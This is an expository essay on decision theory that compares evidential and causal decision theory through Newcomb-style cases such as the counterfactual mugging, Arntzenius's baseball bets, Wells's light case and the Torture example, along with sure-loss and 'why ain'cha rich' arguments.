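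Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, thinks cases like Optional Newcomb reveal a fault in EDT. Suppose a friend has the same beliefs and desires as you and then learns something more. He can't tell you what he learned, but he can advise you. Arntzenius says you should surely take his advice, and that your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend. He concludes that how desirable an act seems now should equal how desirable you expect it to seem, on average, after you learn more.

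EDT violates this principle. In Arntzenius's example, Mary can take box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or take it together with box B, which holds $1. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so the news value is $9 for A alone and $2 for both boxes. Once she has seen the contents, taking both is better by $1, whatever she saw. She knows this in advance but still prefers to take A alone. Your present credence in a proposition should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later, but this doesn't generally hold for credences conditional on an act, which EDT uses.

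A defender of EDT can question the comparison with the friend. The friend will advise taking both boxes whatever he sees, so Mary learns nothing about their contents from his advice. If she would ignore the same advice from a stranger who hadn't looked, it is unclear why she should defer to the friend. Arntzenius would answer that she knows the advice is right whatever the boxes contain. But this repeats the dominance argument for taking both boxes, and someone who has already rejected that argument will probably not accept it from a friend.

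The covered coin doesn't violate Arntzenius's principle. Learning that one is disposed to pay on tails is worth $10,000 to an agent that has seen heads and −$100 to one that has seen tails. The average is $4,950, which is what learning it is worth before looking. Unlike Mary, who is certain to change her mind, the agent changes its mind only if it sees tails. But the predictor makes the prize on heads depend on what the agent would do on tails.

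### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius has another case, in which the unwelcome information is about a bet. Mary, who follows EDT, bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. She is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of the games in the long run, and before each game she must choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
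| Bet on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 | gains 70 cents |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 | loses 70 cents |

Without any announcement, she would bet on the Yankees. But just before she chooses, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her either "you will win your bet" or "you will lose your bet". If she hears that she will win, the Yankees bet pays $1 and the Red Sox bet pays $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet costs her $2 and the Red Sox bet costs her $1. EDT recommends the Red Sox bet in both cases, so she always makes it and loses an average of 70 cents a game.

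Before the announcement, she avoids this mistake by following EDT. The Red Sox bet pays more if it wins and costs less if it loses, but she knows that it is much less likely to win. Once she is certain that she will win, or certain that she will lose, she expects that result whichever bet she takes, so the difference in their chances no longer affects the calculation.

Mary can work all this out beforehand. If she could cover her ears, she would expect to gain 70 cents instead of losing 70 cents, so EDT recommends paying up to $1.40 a game not to hear the predictor. By contrast, hearing who will win the game would be worth 40 cents to her, because she would then win $1 nine times out of ten and $2 the other time, an average of $1.10.

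Arntzenius says that an agent who follows CDT does better, because it bets on the Yankees after either announcement. His calculation keeps the agent's credence in a Yankees win at 90%, and a footnote explains that this requires an agent with no opinion about which bet it will make. Without that assumption, CDT can become unstable. Suppose the agent is sure it will bet on the Yankees and hears that it will lose. It should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the other bet look better. But if it becomes sure it will bet on the Red Sox, it should conclude that the Yankees will win, and it will want to switch back. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow quotes Lewis's remark that decisions made with foreknowledge of their results are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

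### How Ahmed and Price reply

Arntzenius offered his baseball case as an answer to one-boxers who point to their greater winnings. Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price defended the one-boxers' argument in a 2012 reply. According to Weatherson's account in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), they reason that one-boxers get more on average and everyone can see that they do, so CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option. The baseball case seems to support the same charge against EDT.

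Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed and Price find two things odd about the case: its predictions about whether a bet will win, and its use of an argument that applies only to long-run tendencies. The first criticism has some force, because the announcement concerns something that depends on Mary's own choice, which isn't what people usually mean by looking before they leap, and because she profits from a forecast of the game itself. But a predictor who can forecast both her choice and the game can forecast whether her bet will win, so the case is no stranger than Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The second criticism is harder for Ahmed and Price to make, because their own argument starts from the average returns to one-boxing.

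Ahmed's 2014 book gives a fuller answer, which Schwarz discusses in his post *Why ain'cha rich?*. On Ahmed's account, what is foreseeable depends on the evidence the agent has when it chooses. Mary has already heard the announcement when she chooses. If she knows she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox bet and only $1 from the Yankees bet, so the Red Sox bet isn't foreseeably worse.

Over 100 games, of which the Yankees win 90, the results look like this:

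| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | 90 times, gains $90 | 10 times, loses $20 | gains $70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | 10 times, gains $20 | 90 times, loses $90 | loses $70 |

Ahmed compares people who have heard the same announcement, and among them those who bet on the Red Sox do better by $1 a game. Arntzenius compares the totals, and those who bet on the Red Sox do worse overall because in nine games out of ten they hear that they will lose.

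Schwarz objects that Ahmed's sense of "foreseeable" builds EDT into the test, since it ranks each act by its expected payoff conditional on the act and the agent's evidence at the time. Causal theorists prefer to compare only agents who face the same facts outside their control, such as the same contents of the opaque box, but Schwarz admits that they have no neutral defence of this comparison either.

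Ahmed's reply defends Mary's bet once she has heard the announcement, but it gives her no reason to want to hear it. Before the predictor speaks, her evidence indicates that listening will turn an expected gain of 70 cents into an expected loss of 70 cents, so even in Ahmed's sense, listening is foreseeably worse for her than covering her ears. A follower of EDT can accept this and cover her ears, but if she can't cover them, she has to bet in a way that she would have paid to prevent.

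### A later choice or an unpleasant truth

People avoid information for at least two reasons. They may be guarding against what they would do with it, as when an examiner asks not to see the names on the scripts because he is afraid of marking his friends too generously. Or they may want to be spared the news, as when a patient leaves an envelope unopened because she can't bear to read that she is ill.

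To tell which reason is at work, we can take away the later choice. Suppose the agent has already authorised the $100 and can't withdraw it, and someone then offers to uncover the coin. It expects $4,950 whether it looks or not, so EDT gives it no reason to pay for the cover, even though it may be about to see that it has lost $100. The result is the same in the other cases:

| Case | Most that EDT would pay to avoid the information | The same, if the later choice is already fixed |
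|---|---|---|
| Covered coin, perfect predictor | $4,950 | nothing |
| Optional Newcomb, accuracy 0.99 | $979,000 | nothing |
| Yankees and Red Sox, per game | $1.40 | nothing |

In all these cases, EDT recommends avoiding the information only to guard against a later choice. Isaacs and Levinstein describe Optional Newcomb in the same way. The agent would rather commit its later self to taking one box and save the dollar. Since it can't, the dollar is a small price for keeping its later self ignorant. They consider their Torture case more damaging, because no later decision depends on what the prisoner buys and he avoids only bad news. Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news therefore fits Torture better than the covered coin.

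EDT doesn't tell the patient to leave her envelope closed. If opening it is no evidence about her health, she is just as likely to be ill either way. She may have another reason to leave it closed if reading the result would itself make her miserable, but then the information isn't free, and CDT also takes her misery into account. In a milder example that Schwarz adapts from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography would rather not read a plot summary first, because knowing who the villain is would spoil the novel.

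People who guard against their own later choices usually expect to go wrong. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless. He arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does. The first precaution corresponds to the cover on the coin, and the second to the contract to pay. But the belief that the EDT agent wants to avoid is true, since the agent would get it by looking at a coin in good light. Nor does the agent expect to reason badly afterwards. Refusing to pay after tails will be the right choice by EDT's own standard, yet the agent will pay thousands of dollars to avoid being in a position to make it.

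A defender can say that this is to be expected when somebody else is watching. Negotiators sometimes do better when the other side knows they can't receive new offers, and nobody thinks less of their reasoning for it. The comparison works when an agent's ignorance changes how others treat it. In the covered coin case, though, the predictor may have made its forecast long before, and then the agent's ignorance is only evidence of how the predictor has treated the agent.

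### Do other theories ever pay to stay ignorant?

A CDT agent does not pay for the cover if the predictor has already made its forecast. Authorising the $100 could no longer bring about the prize, so the agent refuses to authorise it whether or not it looks, and does not care whether it sees the coin. In Optional Newcomb, the agent takes both boxes in any case and keeps its dollar.

The order of events matters, however. Suppose the predictor works out what the agent would have answered on tails only after the agent has answered. If the agent hasn't looked at the coin, authorising the payment now causes the predictor to award the prize on heads, so CDT recommends authorising it. If the agent has seen tails, CDT recommends refusing. In this case, a CDT agent would also pay up to $4,950 to keep the coin covered, because looking would affect how the predictor treats it.

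Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for CDT as long as the information is free and concerns only the causal state of the world. Schwarz doubts the proof and offers two counterexamples. In one, Rain, you must take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to, and left the other box empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

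If you don't look, you will take the white box, which CDT values at $1. If you do look, you will become confident that the predictor expected you to look, and you will take the black box. But CDT evaluates looking with your present credences, which make the black box worth only 50 cents. So it recommends not looking, even if you have to pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. The harm comes from what you would learn about the predictor by noticing that you had looked, since the weather itself has nothing to do with the money.

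In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about the contents. You are handed a note naming the box by someone who has seen where the dollar is, but you are only 90% confident that the note is truthful. You can expect the full dollar if you leave the note unread and follow your inclination, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it.

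Ahmed and Salow have a case without a predictor that threatens Good's theorem under either theory. A clock has no marks on its face and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. If you glance at it, you can tell where the hand is only to within one position. You may buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is even and buy the bet on even, which loses. A glance leads you to buy the losing bet at every other position too, so you should be willing to pay up to 60 cents not to look. The case depends on the disputed claim that you can have this evidence without being able to tell exactly what your evidence is. If you could tell, you would work out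 that the hand was at 53.

An updateless agent has no reason to pay to have the coin covered. It authorises the $100 even after seeing tails, so it expects $4,950 whether it looks or not. More generally, looking gives it more plans to choose from and takes none away, because it can always plan to act as it would have without looking. This holds as long as the predictor responds only to what the agent would do with the information and not to the looking itself. In Rain, the predictor does respond to the looking. If her forecasts are almost always right, the plan to look and take the black box is worth about $1, and the plan not to look and to take the white box is worth about $2. An agent following updateless EDT would therefore pay nearly a dollar not to find out whether it is raining.

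## Does the theory leave its followers worse off?

Before it sees the coin, an EDT agent will spend money to make sure that it later agrees to pay the $100. An updateless agent agrees to pay without spending anything first. Critics call the EDT agent incoherent, which can mean three different things. One is that its preferences reverse over time although its values stay the same. Another is that it accepts a sure loss, a set of offers that it finds acceptable one by one but that together cost it money however the facts turn out. The third is that it does foreseeably worse than followers of a rival theory, by the same standard EDT's defenders use when they point to the winnings of one-boxers. Any one of these charges can be true of an agent without the others.

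### When preferences reverse

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, uses the name Dynamic Consistency for the principle that it is rational to choose a plan in advance if and only if it is rational to carry it out at each step. An EDT agent in the mugging violates this principle because it would plan in advance to pay and then refuse after tails, so the charge of reversal is correct. This can happen even if the agent's basic desires don't change, it updates its credences in the standard way, and it knows that it will choose rationally at every step, though one might expect the principle to hold under these conditions.

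A reversal is less clearly a fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that both theories produce them. CDT reverses in Newcomb's problem after the predictor examines the agent, because the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. EDT reverses in the transparent version after the agent sees the contents, because its choice is no longer evidence about them. In the mugging, the agent reverses because it learns that the coin landed tails. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that at least some reversals of this kind are weak evidence against a theory. They add that people usually object to a reversal because somebody could turn it into a sure loss.

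### Selling a commitment and then a release

The mugging on its own involves no sure loss. With a perfect predictor, the payer does better on heads and the refuser does better on tails, so neither disposition dominates.

To exploit the reversal, a trader has to make two sales. Before the toss, she sells the agent a contract for $500, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if the coin lands tails and it doesn't pay the predictor. The agent values this commitment at $4,950, so it buys. If the coin lands tails, the agent has to choose between paying the predictor $100 and forfeiting $1,000. The trader then offers to cancel the contract for $50. The agent accepts, because this is cheaper than paying the predictor, and then refuses to pay the predictor.

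A perfect predictor foresees the whole episode. If the coin lands heads, it knows that the agent would have bought its way out on tails, so it withholds the $10,000:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | −$500 | −$500 |
| Release | no offer | −$50 |
| Dealings with the predictor | $0 | $0 |
| Total | −$500 | −$550 |

This works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows it will be offered the release can work out that it would accept and that the predictor would foresee this. The contract is then worthless, so the agent declines it and gains and loses nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same difficulty for a seller who hopes to charge a customer first for a purchase and then for undoing it.

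The trader could keep the release secret until the coin has landed. But she would then profit from knowledge the agent lacks, and philosophers usually take a sure loss to show irrationality only when the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. If the predictor also did not foresee the release, it would pay the agent $10,000 on heads, and there would be no sure loss.

An EDT agent that looks ahead can still end up with less money than an updateless agent. Suppose the trader sells the contract for $500 and everyone knows that she will never cancel it. The EDT agent buys it and ends up with $9,500 on heads or −$600 on tails. An updateless agent declines the contract, pays on tails anyway, and ends up with $10,000 or −$100. The EDT agent is $500 worse off than the updateless agent whichever way the coin lands, although it hasn't suffered a sure loss, since it may win $9,500. Its defender can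 say that it needed the contract because it couldn't rely on itself to pay without one.

EDT agents do accept sure losses in other problems. Those that follow the self-indication assumption accept one in Briggs's bets, and EDT agents accept one in Conitzer's white and black rooms whichever of the three rules for self-locating belief they follow. Those cases depend on memory loss or on two people who reason alike, and the counterfactual mugging involves neither.

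### The argument from winnings

EDT's defenders themselves brought average winnings into the debate. In their version of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is rational because it foreseeably does better.

Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), distinguishes two ways to understand this argument. If it takes a rational choice to be the one with the highest expected return, it assumes its conclusion, because that expected return is the news value. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, and the best explanation is supposed to be that one-boxers choose better.

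Wells answers with a case called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both boxes. Blue becomes far richer, even though Blue leaves $1,000 behind each time. The best explanation is that the observer favours blue eyes. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, then one-boxers are rich because they have this property, and two-boxers never had the same opportunity.

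An evidentialist can accept the verdict on Bluecomb but deny that Newcomb's problem is analogous. Blue already knows their own eye colour, so taking one box gives Blue no evidence about the contents, and EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the scan found, and the agent's choice is evidence about the result. Anyone who treats the two cases alike must already believe that such evidence is irrelevant to the choice.

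Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against the reply about opportunities. In a Frankfurt case, an agent makes a choice without interference, but someone would have intervened if the agent had been about to choose differently. Advocates of these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they never had the opportunity to win the million.

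In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists. The host offers people with a record of supporting CDT a five-star menu, and offers supporters of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would judge the theories by who ate better. Winnings are relevant only if the agents faced the same choice, and each side has its own view of what makes two choices the same. Schwarz concludes that arguments from winnings always beg the question. Wells, by contrast, thinks winnings can be good evidence if everyone has an equal opportunity, and he tries to build a case against EDT that meets this condition.

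### A light and a $2,000 fee

In Wells's case, a distributor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the distributor puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box; if it lands tails, an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either free or for $3,000. Paying brings no benefit, so without further information both evidential and causal decision theory recommend taking it free.

After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and then sets a light:

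| | Predictor expects the agent to pay | Predictor expects the agent to take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | on or off, by a fair toss | on |
| Invoice in the box | off | off or on, by a fair toss |

The agent can look at the light before choosing. Not looking costs $2,000.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor expected this, and the light could be on only if the box holds the cheque, so the agent is certain to gain $3,000. If the agent takes the box free, the chance of a cheque is two-thirds and the average gain is $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. It also recommends paying if the light is off, because taking the box free guarantees the invoice and a loss of $4,000, while paying leaves a one-third chance of a cheque and an average loss of $3,667.

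Before it looks, the agent wants its later self to take the box free, which is worth $1,000 on average. But it foresees that if it looks and sees the light, it will pay, and that looking would therefore lose it $2,000 on average. So it pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box free whatever it sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

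The contents of the box depend only on a fair coin, so followers of the two theories find cheques equally often. But the EDT agent ends up $2,000 worse off than the CDT agent in both cases. If the box contains a cheque, the EDT agent gains $4,000 and the CDT agent gains $6,000. If it contains an invoice, the EDT agent loses $6,000 and the CDT agent loses $4,000.

The choice after seeing the light has the same pattern as Arntzenius's baseball bets. For people who do look, the results are:

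| | Light on | Light off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for the box | 25% of the time, gains $3,000 | 75% of the time, loses $3,667 | loses $2,000 |
| Takes it free | 75% of the time, gains $2,667 | 25% of the time, loses $4,000 | gains $1,000 |

People who pay do better than people who don't, whether the light is on or off, but they do worse overall because they see the light off much more often.

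Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), argues that four decision problems can arise from Wells's example, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. According to Weatherson's account of the reply, the two agents have different evidence when they decide whether to look, because the EDT agent knows that it will follow EDT at the second stage and the CDT agent knows that it will follow CDT. This affects the choice, since even a CDT agent would spend the $2,000 if it expected to become an EDT agent before the second stage.

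Isaacs and Levinstein accept this objection to Wells, although they reject EDT. Weatherson thinks it proves too much. The one-boxer and the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, since the one-boxer believes that the opaque box is full and the two-boxer believes that it is empty. If such a difference makes a comparison of winnings unfair, then EDT's defenders can't reject Wells's comparison on these grounds without also giving up their own comparison in Newcomb's problem, where they introduced the argument.

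Defenders of EDT might instead say that the EDT agent loses only because it can't bind itself to take the box for free. Wells answers that neither group of agents can bind itself, so this inability doesn't explain why one group does worse than the other.

### Showing one's hand

Weatherson has a game that avoids the difference in evidence. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees the result. The agent then announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor, which hasn't seen the coin but has already forecast what the agent would announce on each side, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

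| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

The predictor tries only to guess correctly. If it expected the same announcement whichever way the coin landed, it learns nothing about the coin and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if the announcement surprises it.

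On heads, every theory recommends Up, since the worst result of Up is 40 and the best result of Down is 0. Everyone knows this, including the predictor. On tails, the average payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected Up on tails | Predictor expected Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| Agent announces Down | 22 | 44 |

If the forecast is almost certainly right, EDT recommends Down, for a payoff of 44 rather than 34. An EDT agent's announcement therefore always reveals how the coin landed. The agent gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

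Neither announcement is better in both columns, so the basic principle of CDT doesn't determine which to make, and causal theorists disagree. Gallow's version in effect adds up each row, which gives 74 for Up and 66 for Down. His follower announces Up on both sides, so the predictor has to guess at random. The four possible payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, which average 127.

On tails, both agents believe that they would have announced Up on heads and that the predictor knew this. Their different choices on tails therefore don't come from different evidence about what they would do elsewhere, so Ahmed's reply to Wells doesn't apply.

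The game closely resembles the counterfactual mugging. An agent disposed to announce Up on tails gets 34 points instead of 44 if the coin lands tails, but an average of 220 instead of 40 if it lands heads. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the toss would commit to announcing Up, but once it has seen tails, it disregards the gain on heads.

Gallow's version of CDT disregards that gain as well. If we replace the payoff of 400 with any positive x, both agents choose as before. The EDT agent still averages 42, and Gallow's follower averages (108 + x) / 4, which is 39.5 if x is 50. Gallow's follower averages more than the EDT agent only if x is above 60, even though x is a payoff on heads and the agents differ only on tails. Gallow's follower does better in the original game by luck, since its reasons for announcing Up have nothing to do with the 400.

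The game also doesn't favour every causal theory. Arntzenius's and Johan Gustafsson's versions agree with EDT on tails, so their followers earn the same 42. Others permit either announcement, or make the choice depend on what the agent initially expected to do. So Weatherson doesn't use the game to argue against EDT. He concludes that EDT's defenders can't consistently rely on the argument from winnings, because it sometimes favours their theory and sometimes a rival. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as functional decision theory may use that argument.

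### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein base their case against EDT on an example called Torture, which has no predictor. Captors have abducted John and tossed a fair coin in private. They will free him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and green otherwise. If it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later round shows red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

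If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, he has to consider that this may be the second round and that he may have rigged the light in the first. The color of a rigged light isn't evidence about the coin, so seeing red is weaker evidence of torture. Paying lowers his credence in torture without changing what will happen to him.

This reasoning depends on how John should treat his uncertainty about which round he is in. Some philosophers accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this view, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. The minimal self-sampling assumption has the same consequence. He can then rule out only the case of two green lights. His credence in torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends keeping the dollar.

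Isaacs and Levinstein add a second fair coin so that their argument doesn't depend on rejecting this thesis. This coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so the answer is the same on all the main views about self-locating belief.

Suppose he sees a dim red light. It is equally likely that the first or the second light is the dim one. On tails, the first light is red with a probability of 0.9. If John pays whenever he sees red, the second is red with a probability of 0.99: either the first was red and he rigged the device (0.9), or the first was green and the second came up red anyway (0.1 × 0.9). On heads, the corresponding probabilities are 0.1 and 0.19. His credence in torture is therefore:

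If he pays: (0.9 + 0.99) / (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) = 1.89 / 2.18 ≈ 0.867

If he doesn't pay: (0.9 + 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8 / 2 = 0.9

The difference is about 3.3 percentage points, and paying costs John at most $2 over the two rounds. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if escaping torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

Imagine 2,000 prisoners, half of whose coins landed tails:

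| | Red lights among the 1,000 who face torture | Red lights among the 1,000 who go free | Share of red lights that precede torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay on red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |
| None pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

The captors torture 1,000 people whether or not the prisoners pay. Paying adds 90 red lights among the prisoners who are tortured and 90 among those who go free. Since far fewer of those who go free would otherwise see red, the extra lights make a red light a less reliable sign of torture.

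Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns customers the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends false warnings at random. Each warning would then be less worrying, but customers would have just as many migraines. EDT doesn't recommend buying the false warnings, because the purchase wouldn't change the risk. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid in an earlier round.

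Several of EDT's usual defences don't help here. John gains nothing from noticing his own inclinations, since what matters is whether he pays. Blaming the memory loss doesn't help either, since a version with twins who choose alike removes it. Jeffrey's ratification requirement would probably change the recommendation, but Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that rationality requires it, because in some problems it rules out every act.

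A defender can still point out, using the comparison EDT makes elsewhere, that when people see red, torture follows less often for those who pay. In the mugging, the matching comparison reflects a real difference in money, since those who refuse after tails keep their $100. In Torture, whether the coin lands heads or tails, payers have less money than they would otherwise have had and face torture just as often. Before the first round, John would want to be someone who doesn't pay. Torture therefore gives much stronger support than the mugging does to the charge that EDT leaves its followers worse off.

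### Causal decision theory and its sure loss

CDT has similar problems, such as Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz examines in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before learning the contents, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

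| Choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets on a right forecast | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets on a wrong forecast | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bets on a right forecast | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bets on a wrong forecast | $175 | −$25 |

By the time of the bet, the agent has chosen its boxes and is almost certain that the predictor foresaw the choice, so CDT recommends betting that the prediction was right. But each pair of choices that includes this bet is $50 worse, in both columns, than the pair that reverses both choices. Two-boxers reject taking one box because taking both is certain to do better. Ahmed asks why they should then accept a sequence of acts when another sequence is certain to do better.

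Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Under the version of CDT he favours, the agent takes one box, bets that the forecast is right and expects $125. EDT recommends the same two choices, so CDT's followers end up no poorer than EDT's in this case.

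EDT's defenders can use his answer too, and DiGiovanni's case for refusing after tails already relies on much the same point. A causal theorist who defends CDT in this way can no longer object that EDT is irrational simply because its recommendations don't together form the best plan.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which CDT's followers do lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3. That box is worth 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents by buying it.

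Under CDT he buys one anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy nothing, the first box or the second:

Pr(first box holds $3) = p₀ + p₂

Pr(second box holds $3) = p₀ + p₁

Since the three credences add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so CDT recommends paying $1 for it. After paying, the buyer can conclude from his choice that the box is probably empty. EDT recommends buying neither box.

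The seller can make this expected loss certain by visiting the buyer the day before and offering to cancel the sale for 20 cents. At that point, the buyer knows that he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and he expects to lose 25 cents on average by doing so. He therefore pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept his money by declining both offers. Unlike the trader with the contract and the release, this seller succeeds against a buyer who looks ahead.

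Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives a more general method. The agent can bet on the outcome as part of its act, when CDT uses one set of expectations, and again immediately afterwards, when it has learned from what it did. An agent that expects the second bet might decline the first, but the offer to cancel the sale prevents this.

A supporter of CDT might doubt that the seller could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any accuracy above one half is enough if she adjusts the sum in the boxes. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents. Tossing a coin wouldn't protect the buyer if the seller could see him do it and then emptied the boxes. Committing to the best plan beforehand would prevent the sure loss of 20 cents but not the original purchase,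 which involves only one choice. Risk aversion might help more. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that in similar cases CDT recommends the risky act only if the agent is neutral about risk.

The offer to cancel works against EDT as well. Suppose the predictor in XOR Blackmail approaches the homeowner before any letter and offers to leave her alone for $500. She knows she would pay if a letter came, so her expected loss is $10,990. Buying the promise reduces it to $10,500, so she accepts. If she had declined and then ignored any letter, she would have been $500 better off whether or not she had termites. That is a sure loss in the same sense as the buyer's 20 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer could still reply that the cases differ, because the homeowner would change her mind in response to a letter, whereas nothing relevant happens to the buyer between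 the two days.

### How far a theory fixes the forecast

Arguments from winnings usually compare how much existing one-boxers and two-boxers win. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposed instead comparing how much people would win on average if a policy-maker imposed each decision theory on a whole population, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the predictor's forecasts would change along with the theory.

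In his model, the forecast can depend on background facts such as age, sex and education, and also on the agent's decision theory. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Imposing CDT makes everyone take both boxes, and imposing EDT makes everyone take one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. Then:

Average winnings under CDT − average winnings under EDT = x − Δz

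CDT does better if Δ is less than x / z. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.001.

A predictor who studied people's eye movements or brain activity might detect the theory they had learned. If Δ were 1, imposing EDT would make people $999,000 richer on average than imposing CDT. A predictor who looked only at age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whichever theory people learned, so Δ would be zero. Imposing EDT would then add no money to the boxes, and everyone would leave $1,000 behind.

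Both predictors could have excellent records before the policy-maker acts. If education strongly influenced which theory people follow, forecasts from education would usually be right, and one-boxers would be much richer than two-boxers. We therefore can't infer from their average winnings whether someone who switched to EDT would become richer. This makes Wells's complaint about unequal opportunities more precise, but it doesn't show that CDT is the better theory to adopt. If switching everyone from EDT to CDT raised the probability of a two-box forecast by even a fifth of a percentage point, the population would be poorer.

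Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if people have correct beliefs about their population and a theory affects their winnings only through their acts. His model covers a single choice between two acts, so it doesn't apply directly to the two-stage cases.

A similar calculation works for the counterfactual mugging. Let Δ now be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects payment when the theory imposed is one that pays instead of one that refuses. The average gain per person is 5,000Δ − 50, which is positive if Δ is above 1%. Nesov's predictor works out exactly what each agent would do, so Δ is 1 and the gain is $4,950. If the predictor looked only at people's education, Δ would be 0 and the average loss would be $50.

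A defender of EDT can accept this calculation and still recommend refusing after tails, because an agent that has seen tails isn't choosing a theory for a population.
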